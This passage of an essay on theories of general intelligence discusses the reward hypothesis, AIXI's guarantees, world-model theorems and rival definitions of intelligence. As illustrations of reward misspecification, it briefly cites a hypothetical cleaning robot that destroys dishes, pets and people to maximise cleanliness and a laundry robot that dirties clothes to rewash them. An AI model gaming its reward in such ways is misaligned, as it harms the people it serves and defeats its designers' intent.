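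Silver and colleagues anticipate the triviality objection. They accept that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, but say that their hypothesis is much stronger because it concerns abilities that nobody rewards. They also conjecture that a powerful enough learner, placed in a complex environment, would in practice become generally intelligent. They do not guarantee how long this would take, and they admit that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

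### Is the argument circular?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat compares the hypothesis to a joke in Molière, in which a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat thinks this is like explaining wealth by the accumulation of money.

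This is fair criticism of one step in the argument. If success in an environment requires certain abilities, it follows by logic alone that whatever succeeds there has them. But a biologist can test a squirrel's memory without mentioning reward, by watching whether it goes back to the right places. The claim that hunger leads to a good memory is therefore empirical, and depends on whether the squirrel's surroundings require memory and whether evolution or learning can supply it.

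Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the hypothesis is false. A robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including dishes, pets and people. If this is a counterexample, the hypothesis isn't empty, because an empty claim has no counterexamples. But it is only a partial counterexample. The robot would still need perception, planning and motor control, and perhaps more cunning than one that washes dishes, though it wouldn't need the ability to get on with children. Reward might therefore be enough to produce intelligence but not the behaviour a designer wants.

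Glukhov has a better argument, which concerns innovators. A typical innovator can expect to gain little from innovating, or even to lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A defender of the hypothesis can add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the innovator's reward. But Glukhov objects that once the reward includes everything that might move a person, nobody can identify what the innovator is maximising. The claim that innovators maximise their wealth is testable and probably false, but it becomes untestable when the reward also includes whatever else would explain their behaviour.

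Roitblat likewise complains that reward explains behaviour only after the fact, and borrows an example from Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would infer that the person had been rewarded in the past for saying that word when they saw some feature of the painting. But the person might have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could have explained those remarks in the same way.

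Roitblat also points out how much AlphaZero's designers gave it, including the rules, the set of possible moves and a method of searching through them. AlphaZero used reward to choose among options that people had supplied. Silver and colleagues allow for some built-in knowledge, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it can learn what lions do. This is reasonable, but it gives defenders another way to excuse failure. If an agent doesn't become intelligent, they can say that it started with too little built-in knowledge, that its environment wasn't rich enough or that its learning method was poor.

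### What would count against it?

To test the hypothesis, someone would have to choose the reward, the environment and the learning method before seeing the results. The claim that many rewards lead to similar abilities is probably the easiest part to test. An experimenter could put copies of a learner into one simulated world and reward some for collecting pebbles, some for finding food and some for avoiding damage. If only the pebble collectors learned to plan and use tools, the choice of reward would matter more than Silver and colleagues expect.

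The explanation for the squirrel's bluffing can also be tested. If squirrels bluff only to protect their food, bluffing should fade over many generations in places without thieves, because it takes effort. If it didn't fade, that would count against the explanation, but less strongly if there had been little time for it to evolve away.

Nobody has defined a rich environment, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues treat the natural world as complex enough to require intelligence, and suggest reproductive success as one reward that drove it. But Glukhov notes that plants, which nobody would call generally intelligent, are the most successful organisms on Earth by total mass. A defender can reply that a plant's surroundings offer it few useful actions. Richness would then depend on what the agent can perceive and do. Silver and colleagues give no way to measure it,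 so a defender can explain any failure by saying the environment wasn't rich enough.

Alexander proposes a different kind of test in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself*. Designing reinforcement-learning agents takes intelligence, and people can do it, so if reward is enough, some reward should lead an agent to do it too. Rewarding the agent for every design would only encourage it to produce simple ones quickly, so the environment would need a way to measure how good the designs are. If people can design sufficiently good agents but no reward can lead an agent to do the same, reward isn't enough for at least one human ability.

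Alexander also shows why testing abilities one at a time would never be enough. An agent that can learn chess should also be able to design an agent that learns chess, then an agent that designs chess-learning agents, and so on without end.

According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has just begun to automate AI research. Although this may look like a start on Alexander's test, it can't show that reward alone would have been enough, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including papers about reinforcement learning, before their developers train them with rewards. Nor does it refute the hypothesis, which doesn't claim that reward is the only route to intelligence.

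Silver and colleagues predicted in 2021 that that other route, learning to predict text, might not be enough for the full range of linguistic abilities, such as using language to deal with unforeseen events. They also wrote that imitating people might not lead to creative new behaviour. Developers have since added training with rewards to text prediction, which fits the prediction. But "might not be enough" is a cautious claim that would have been hard to prove wrong.

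### What AIXI's theorems guarantee

The framework's theorems are more precise than the reward hypothesis, but some of them are less informative than they sound. One example is AIXI's best-known guarantee, that no agent does better on average under the universal prior. If $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, the value of a policy in the mixture ξ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

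Hutter defined AIXI as the policy that maximizes this sum, so the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition.

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history if some single policy could do so in every environment on AIXI's list, even if AIXI doesn't know which policy that is. Kim and Lee call this property remarkable.

The argument uses a policy's shortfall, which is the gap between its value in an environment and the best possible value there. Suppose that, after a long history, the unknown good policy has an average shortfall of 0.0001, weighted by AIXI's current beliefs. AIXI has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is also at most 0.0001. Shortfalls are never negative, so those in other environments can't offset a large one in the true environment. If AIXI gives the true environment a probability of at least 0.01, its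 shortfall there is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. As the history grows, the good policy's average shortfall shrinks to zero but the probability of the true environment does not, so AIXI's shortfall in the true environment also shrinks to zero.

The theorem's guarantee depends on whether a good policy exists. Suppose pressing the left button always earns 0.5, while the right button earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another. If the other agent has only ever pressed the left button, its history is the same in both environments, and no policy can be optimal in both. The theorem then guarantees nothing, so it doesn't conflict with the dogmatic priors that stop AIXI from exploring. It shows that AIXI makes good use of the evidence it has, without guaranteeing that AIXI will gather enough.

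### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

A more surprising theorem concerns agents that someone might build. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from perceiving and acting without any internal representation. Many engineers have since built "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning to predict what will happen.

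Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities.

Their agent follows instructions instead of collecting reward. An instruction may list several sub-goals in order or offer a choice of lists, such as "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and report it". An instruction's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. An agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every instruction of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

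Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who knows how the agent would respond to each instruction can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, and one at depth 5,001 gives an estimate within 0.01. An agent that is only guaranteed half the best possible success rate needs depth 101 to give an estimate within 0.1.

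In the proof, we offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a certain movement lets a robot pick up an egg. We tell the robot to turn left or right and then make the movement a hundred times. If it turns left, its goal is to succeed more than $k$ times, and if it turns right, at most $k$ times. A competent robot turns left when $k$ is low and right when $k$ is high. If it switches at 70, the movement must work about 70% of the time. An imperfect robot might choose wrongly when $k$ is near 70, because the two goals are about equally likely to be met, but not when $k$ is 40, because turning right would almost certainly fail.

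The result was not guaranteed, since it fails for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from an agent that is only competent at goals for the next step. Such an agent may know that the left button is more likely than the right to light a lamp, but it would press the left button whether the chances were 2 per cent and 1 per cent or 99 per cent and 98 per cent.

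Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a deterministic policy. People often cite the 1970 theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. But a controller that always takes the same action also has a deterministic policy, so the "model" might contain nothing.

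They tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the model recovered from them became more accurate at about the rate the formula suggests. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence, and the theorem did not guarantee that the method would work on them.

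Under the theorem, an agent may still know very little about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the possible error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the event's probability. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their environment.

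Achieving new goals in a familiar environment also requires less knowledge than adapting to a changed one. Suppose a machine's warning light comes on whenever its motor is hot. A robot could achieve any goal involving the machine without knowing whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat. If someone cuts the wire to the light, the robot will need to know. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what.

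### From theory to working agents

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and Silver, built MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that came top in Legg and Veness's tests. They replaced AIXI's list of all computable environments with a large family of simple models that predict the next bit from recent ones. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. This showed that AIXI's equations could guide the design of a working agent, though only in very small environments.

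Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. They compare universal AI theory to thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics doesn't immediately enable anyone to build a modern engine, and concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

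The 2026 agent AIQI predicts its own returns without modelling its environment. Kim and Lee showed that it has guarantees comparable to those previously proved only for agents with explicit models. This answered a question that theorists had repeatedly listed as open, whether such guarantees require an explicit model. Kim and Lee also proved that if several AIQI agents interact and each meets the theorem's conditions, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

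AIQI is compatible with the theorem that general agents contain world models because the two results concern different tasks. AIQI has to do well by one reward, whereas Richens and colleagues assume competence at many goals. A driver who only travels from home to work can learn the best turn at each junction without learning where the other roads go, but a taxi driver who can reach any address must know the streets, whether or not she pictures a map. If an agent like AIQI received a different instruction each time and became good at all of them, its choices would probably reveal a model too.

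### Do language models approximate universal prediction?

Hutter and others now use the theory to explain why training on text works so well. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network trained to predict the next token across many kinds of data learns to do Bayesian inference without being programmed to.

Suppose a network sees many runs of coin tosses. Half the runs come from a fair coin and half from one that lands heads with probability 0.8, and nothing says which is which. The training penalises the network by $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the toss that came up. After three heads in a row, the chance that the coin is biased is

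$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.5^3} \approx 0.80$$

so the best prediction for another head is about 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.74. A network that minimises the average penalty has to give this answer, which is what someone applying Bayes' rule would say. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) reports the general result that a fully trained model of this kind converges to the best Bayesian predictor.

The argument then replaces the two coins with programs drawn at random from the universal prior, a much richer source of data. An ideal network trained on the output of these programs would learn to predict as Solomonoff's predictor does. Genewein and colleagues regard training on the internet as a limited approximation of this, because the internet contains data from a huge variety of processes.

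This last step is the weakest, because people don't write by running random programs, and real networks have limited size and imperfect training. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) begins to address the networks' limitations by bounding the total error of a predictor that only approximates the ideal one.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. A predictor can do well by exploiting statistical patterns without favouring short programs, so a low prediction error doesn't show that a network approximates universal prediction. The binary digits of π, for example, look like coin tosses to a predictor that only counts how often patterns occur, but a short program generates them, so Solomonoff's predictor would eventually predict them almost perfectly. Testing networks on unfamiliar sequences that short programs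 can generate would be more informative than measuring how well they compress ordinary text.

### Prediction and hindsight

The framework's theorems are genuine discoveries, but most of them are about mathematical objects. Its record looks thinner if we count only claims about actual systems and ask whether they came before or after the evidence:

| Claim | When it came | What would count against it |
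|---|---|---|
| Compressing dialogue well enough gives a machine the ability to pass a Turing test | Legg and Hutter reported it in 2007, before large language models | Very good text predictors that still can't hold a conversation |
| Agents competent at many goals contain a model of their world | After experiments had found signs of such models, but before the test of recovering one from an agent's choices | A competent agent whose choices fit no accurate model |
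| Training on internet text approximates universal prediction | After language models had succeeded | Simple rules that networks never learn, however large they are and however long they train |
| Squirrels remember and bluff because this reduces hunger | After biologists had observed the behaviour | Nothing, until someone fixes the reward and the surroundings in advance |

The claim about compression is the best example of foresight, because the mathematics didn't guarantee that any machine would ever predict dialogue well enough to matter. But Legg and Hutter didn't forecast that a machine would do this, or that it would use neural networks.

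### Two frameworks that met the same charge

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models of cognition, which treat the mind as combining prior beliefs with evidence according to Bayes' rule. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much of this work had too little connection to psychological mechanisms. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of the models "just-so stories" because modellers could adjust the assumed beliefs and goals until the models matched the data. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that the critics had misunderstood the models' purpose and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives.

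Each side is right in some cases. Suppose a psychologist asks people to guess how long a film will last, given that it has already run for ninety minutes. If she takes their prior beliefs from the recorded lengths of real films, the model makes a definite prediction that could be wrong. If she chooses whatever prior fits their guesses, she learns much less. Reward plays the same role in "Reward is enough" as the prior does here. It explains behaviour only if there is evidence for it besides that behaviour.

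Defenders of the free energy principle have given a different answer. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things act as if to minimise free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are according to their own model of the world. Critics asked why animals don't then sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders replied that an animal expects to eat and move about, so staying in the room would surprise it. This resembles the defence of reward that counts the innovator's fulfilment as well as pay.

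Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise doesn't produce an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals, such as checkmating an opponent. A defender of surprise minimisation could answer that a chess player expects to win and so finds losing surprising. Any goal can be redescribed as an expectation in this way, just as any behaviour can be described as maximising some reward.

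Friston accepts that the principle can't be falsified, and compares it to Hamilton's principle, from which physicists can derive the laws of motion. On this view, only the models people build with the principle can be tested. That position is reasonable, and it suits the agent-environment framework too, but it sets a high standard. Once physicists put in the masses and forces, they can use Hamilton's principle to calculate where a planet will be next year. Biologists can sometimes use what a squirrel stands to gain and lose to predict which nuts it will bury. Nobody can yet predict from a reward and an environment which general abilities a learner will develop.

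## What else should a theory of general intelligence contain?

Some theorists respond to this gap by writing the abilities into the theory from the start. They have proposed including memory, world models, emotions and an understanding of economic incentives. To choose among these proposals, we need a way to judge which account of intelligence is better.

### Judging a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem around 1950, when scholars disagreed about what "probability" meant. He called his approach explication, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. In his view the replacement can't be right or wrong, but it can be more or less satisfactory. He used four criteria:

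- Similarity: the new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one.
- Exactness: clear rules should connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state general laws.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

People once called whales and seals fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that was less similar to everyday use and more fruitful. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have almost nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

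In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen uses Carnap's criteria to look for a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and machines. Chen considers six candidates:

| Intelligence as | A strength | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Useful in research on people | Developers can build programs just to pass the tests |
| Solving complex problems | Easy to understand | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
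| Maximising reward | Very simple | People and machines may not want the same rewards |
| Adapting to environments | Widely accepted | Includes microbes |
| Learning efficiently | Encourages better designs | Makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Easy to test | Includes weather forecasting systems |

Chen's case against the reward definition begins with the marshmallow experiment, in which children who wait get more marshmallows. If an examiner scores each moment by the reward it brings, a child who eats at once looks more intelligent, but if only the final total counts, a child who planned ahead scores no better than one who waited by accident. Neither problem affects Legg and Hutter's measure much, because it counts total reward, which favours waiting, and uses expected values across many environments, so lucky accidents make little difference.

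Chen also imagines a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can wash them again. But coming up with this trick takes some intelligence, so the problem is the reward its designers chose.

A better objection is that two players may want different things. A person may play a puzzle game for fun while an AI agent plays for the highest score. If the agent scores higher, we can't conclude that it is more intelligent. Comparing how well each satisfies its own desires would be fairer, but nobody knows how to measure a person's internal rewards on the same scale as a machine's.

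Chen classes both Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Pei Wang's as adaptation to environments. Monett and Lewis surveyed researchers and engineers on nine definitions, and Wang's had the highest agreement, at 56 per cent. Chen's main objection is that adaptation covers too much. It would include viruses that infect several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals) that survive freezing and high pressure, and birds that migrate partly by instinct.

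These examples are more of a problem for the wording of the definition than for Legg and Hutter's formula. A tardigrade survives because its body is tough, whereas a policy describes only an agent's choices. A bird that could only follow a fixed route would fail in almost every environment but its own. Chen adds that adaptation means reacting to the present and so neglects planning. But Legg and Hutter's measure rewards planning, even though the definition doesn't mention it, because an agent that never plans will stay at the foot of their playground slide.

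### Predicting and benefiting

Chen's own definition, which combines accurate prediction with the ability to gain from it, has three parts. Spontaneous prediction is slow and needs no trigger, as when someone plans a route across a city. Reactive prediction makes a person jump out of the way of a truck. "Gainability" is the ability to think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be.

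Suppose two people predict a large olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and rents them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen would call the second person more intelligent because she gained more from her prediction.

This definition excludes weather forecasting systems, which don't benefit from their predictions, and viruses, which benefit without predicting anything. It is weaker on exactness. Chen argues that it is exact because it captures many aspects of human prediction, but that is an argument for similarity. Chen also says that current AI mostly lacks spontaneous prediction. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had to set its own subgoals.

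Chen requires the benefit to come from a prediction, so intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the agent. Two agents could take the same actions and collect the same rewards, yet only one might count as intelligent.

### Effects or ingredients?

Legg and Hutter deliberately left requirements for particular abilities out of their definition. They discuss a definition, signed by 52 experts, that lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn from experience. They reply that anyone who lacked one of these abilities would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments, so their own definition already implies them. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are. A machine might succeed using abilities that people don't have, and a fixed list would then count unfairly against it.

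This is a good argument about how to define intelligence, but a theory should also explain how intelligence works. We can define a fast car by how quickly it covers a mile, and it would be a mistake to add that it must run on petrol. But someone who wants to build a fast car, or find out why theirs is slow, needs to know about engines.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, complain that their field has neglected the agent in this way. Researchers can model an environment with a Markov decision process, or with a variant in which the agent sees only part of the current state, but they have no standard mathematical model of an agent. Q-learning isn't such a model, because it is one particular agent, just as chess is one particular environment.

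A policy can be any rule at all, so although Legg and Hutter could call it a model of an agent, it doesn't rule any agents out. A Markov decision process is useful because it excludes environments whose present state leaves out something relevant about the past. Mathematicians proved that the remaining environments always have a best policy that takes the same action whenever the environment is in the same state. A comparable model of agents would exclude some agents and let people prove things about the rest.

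Abel and colleagues think the lack of such a model is holding the field back. For example, researchers struggle to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents, and have no general way to study how limited resources affect an agent. They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and would prefer to study agents that keep improving. They leave open which ingredients an agent needs and whether there are general laws about agents.

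### Sutton's four parts

Sutton's common model is one candidate for a standard model of an agent. He included only parts that many disciplines recognise, and left out anything specific to our world, such as vision, objects, language or other agents. A bicycle courier can illustrate its four parts:

- Perception turns the stream of observations and actions into a summary of the situation, which Sutton calls the subjective state. The courier remembers that a bridge is closed, although she can't see it from where she is.
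- The reactive policy quickly chooses an action based on that summary. She brakes when a car door opens in front of her.
- The value function estimates how much reward is likely to follow. She has a feeling, without working it out, that it is bad to be far from the depot late in the day.
- The transition model predicts where each action would lead. She imagines two routes and takes the one that seems to end better.

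Sutton compares the first three parts to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast and intuitive. Planning with the transition model belongs to the slower System 2.

Perception has to keep up with events, so it can't go through the whole history at every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a related model in which the agent updates its internal state $z$ by a rule

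$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, a_t, e_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's last action and $e_{t+1}$ is an encoded version of the new observation. The state $z_t$ must already contain anything the agent will need from its past. For a program that plays Atari video games, the state may be just the last four frames and the latest action.

Sutton acknowledges that the model does not explicitly include curiosity or exploration. He also left out one of his favourite ideas, that agents set themselves subtasks, because too few disciplines accept it.

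Agreement between disciplines is a good reason to use a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show that an agent needs all four parts. Sutton says few agents have all four fully developed. AIQI, the agent that predicts only its own returns, can come close to optimal without a transition model.

### Synergy and twenty-three constraints

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. Goertzel regards intelligence as open-ended and thinks no number or list of numbers can capture it. One can still measure aspects of an intelligent system, such as its joy, growth, choices and skill at achieving goals. AIXI and similar ideal agents belong to the theory of goal achievement, which Goertzel considers interesting but incomplete.

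Goertzel's main addition is "cognitive synergy", in which different learning processes share their unfinished work and help each other when they get stuck. For example, a logical reasoning program may have a thousand possible next steps in a proof, and a pattern-recognition program could identify which of them worked in similar proofs. Goertzel argues that an agent with limited resources relies heavily on synergy to reach a high level of general intelligence. AIXI wouldn't need it, because it has time to consider everything, so synergy is a claim about how to think with limited resources rather than a requirement for intelligence as such. Goertzel also concedes that nobody has a theory that can guide the design of intelligent machines as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft.

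In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, proposes a much longer list. Bakshi drew up thirty candidate properties and tested them against evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. To stay on the list, a property had to be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to its own level of description, and supported by at least two research traditions. Merging overlapping candidates left twenty-three, which Bakshi calls constraints.

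Bakshi examines six in detail:

- Symbol grounding: an agent's word for fire must be connected to actual fires, not only to other words.
- Causal reasoning: it must be able to work out what would happen if it intervened.
- Embodiment: its concepts must come partly from having a body.
- Cultural transmission: it must inherit knowledge from others and add to it.
- Institutional intelligence: it must be able to take part in rule-governed bodies such as courts.
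- Incentive compatibility: it must be able to reason about agents with private information and different aims.

Bakshi admits to working from "a sample of one", since Bakshi thinks humans are the only general intelligence we can study. The test of necessity is supposed to separate what every general intelligence needs from what people happen to have. But applying that test requires evidence about other possible intelligences, and most of Bakshi's evidence comes from people. Bakshi concedes that the evidence doesn't show that a general intelligence must have a body, so it is hard to see how embodiment passes the test.

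Bakshi's central claim is that none of these constraints reduces to another, so no single advance in AI design can satisfy them all. The argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work on why sciences such as economics don't reduce to physics. Money, for example, can be coins, notes or entries in a bank's computer, so no single kind of physical thing corresponds to it.

Even if Bakshi is right that the constraints are separate in this way, the conclusion about AI design doesn't follow, because one learning process can produce several abilities whose explanations have little in common. For example, a child learns about bargaining and heat with the same brain, though the laws of bargaining don't reduce to the laws of heat.

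Bakshi makes predictions that experiments could refute. One is that progress on symbol grounding won't improve causal reasoning. A strong correlation between scores for the two abilities across different families of AI models would be evidence against this prediction. "Reward is enough" suggests roughly the opposite, that a single learner in a rich environment would develop many such abilities together.

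### What the environment already requires

Legg and Hutter's view suggests a test for any proposed ingredient. We can specify the environments and ask whether an agent could do well in them without that ingredient. If it couldn't, the ingredient follows from the choice of environments, and the theory doesn't need to assume it separately.

Memory passes this test easily. Suppose a lamp flashes one of eight equally likely colours, and a minute later the agent receives a reward of 1 if it names the colour. The environment keeps no record of the colour. If the agent's memory has only $m$ possible states, the agent can answer correctly for at most $m$ of the colours, so its value is at most $m/8$. One bit of memory has two states, which limits the value to 1/4, and a perfect score requires three bits.

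The framework explains why agents need memory, but not how they should use it. Legg and Hutter's policies receive the entire history at every step, so they never have to choose what to remember. An agent with limited memory does have to choose, which is why Sutton's perception component adds something the framework lacks.

A world model is a harder case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it as a belief about the hidden state of the world and a way to update that belief as observations arrive. It must also predict what the agent's interventions would change. Someone who knows only that a falling barometer often comes before rain can't tell whether pushing the needle up would prevent the rain.

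AIQI doesn't need an explicit world model because it pursues a single reward. If we require an agent to handle many different goals, Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that it will have learned to predict its environment, so we don't need to assume a world model separately.

In the interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that language models have the best world models yet built in AI. Sutton disagreed because he doesn't think a system models the world by mimicking what people say. Based on the theorem, an experimenter could investigate this disagreement by giving a language model many goals in the same environment and checking whether its choices reveal accurate predictions.

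Social learning requires other agents, so Sutton's rule excludes it from the common model. Bakshi includes it as part of cultural transmission. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom Bakshi cites, thinks human intelligence is distinctive because knowledge accumulates over generations. Henrich describes small, isolated populations that lost their ancestors' technologies because too few people were left to pass on the skills.

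The value of social learning follows partly from the environment. A lock with three digits has a thousand combinations, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about 500 attempts on average, while an agent that watches somebody else open the lock needs only one. Learning from others helps in any environment where they know something useful. But a program that simulates a knowledgeable person would be very long on most reference machines, so such environments have little weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. Someone who considers social learning central to intelligence has to give these environments more weight.

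Bakshi also suggests that a general intelligence may have to take part in passing knowledge on, not just have access to it. A system trained on court judgments, for example, has never written one that later judges cited. Bakshi admits that this claim is harder to establish. People depend on one another partly because their lives are short, and a machine that could learn for a thousand years might depend on others much less. AI has arguably begun to take part anyway, since mathematicians can cite and build on its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

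### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop asking how intelligent AI models are and ask how general they are. They point out that the models with the best scores on Chollet's ARC tests weren't always the ones that people preferred to use. They define the generality of a model $M$ as

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

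Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. They add that testing a hundred independent tasks instead of one reduces the estimate's error about tenfold.

Dhar and colleagues' formula is close to Legg and Hutter's. Both take a weighted average of results over many tasks, but Dhar and colleagues replace the universal prior with a distribution that the evaluator chooses. This is more practical, since a hospital can test a model on the kinds of tasks that hospitals have. It also means that one model can be more general than another under one hospital's distribution and less general under a different hospital's.

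Dhar and colleagues argue that one can measure generality without assuming that any underlying capacity explains it. They imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second tries to give it a single "athletic intelligence", but the three sports make incompatible demands. The third prepares it for all three and succeeds, because the robot learns a representation that transfers between them. But this shared representation seems much like the athletic intelligence the second engineer was looking for.

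An average can also hide important differences. Of two robots with the same average, one might fail only at the easiest tasks and the other only at the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure based on how success changes with difficulty. If $\psi(h)$ is a robot's success rate at difficulty $h$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty weighted by success, then the spread $S$ is given by

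$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

and the robot's generality is $1/S$. This gives a higher score to a robot that succeeds at everything up to a certain difficulty than to one with the same amount of success scattered over easy and hard tasks.

However, the measure can rate a weaker robot as more general than a stronger one that can do everything the weaker one can and much more. A robot that can do every task up to difficulty 1, and nothing harder, has a spread of about 0.29, while one that can do every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.1. The weaker robot therefore counts as more than thirty times as general. The measure makes sense only for comparing systems of similar overall ability.

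Dhar and colleagues expect some readers to object that intelligence is real, because people who do well at one task often do well at others. They reasonably reply that different tasks may make overlapping demands, so we don't need a single capacity to explain the pattern. Someone choosing between two models for familiar work may need only their average scores. But to predict how a model will do at an untested kind of task, we need to know which demands that task shares with familiar ones and how the model meets them.
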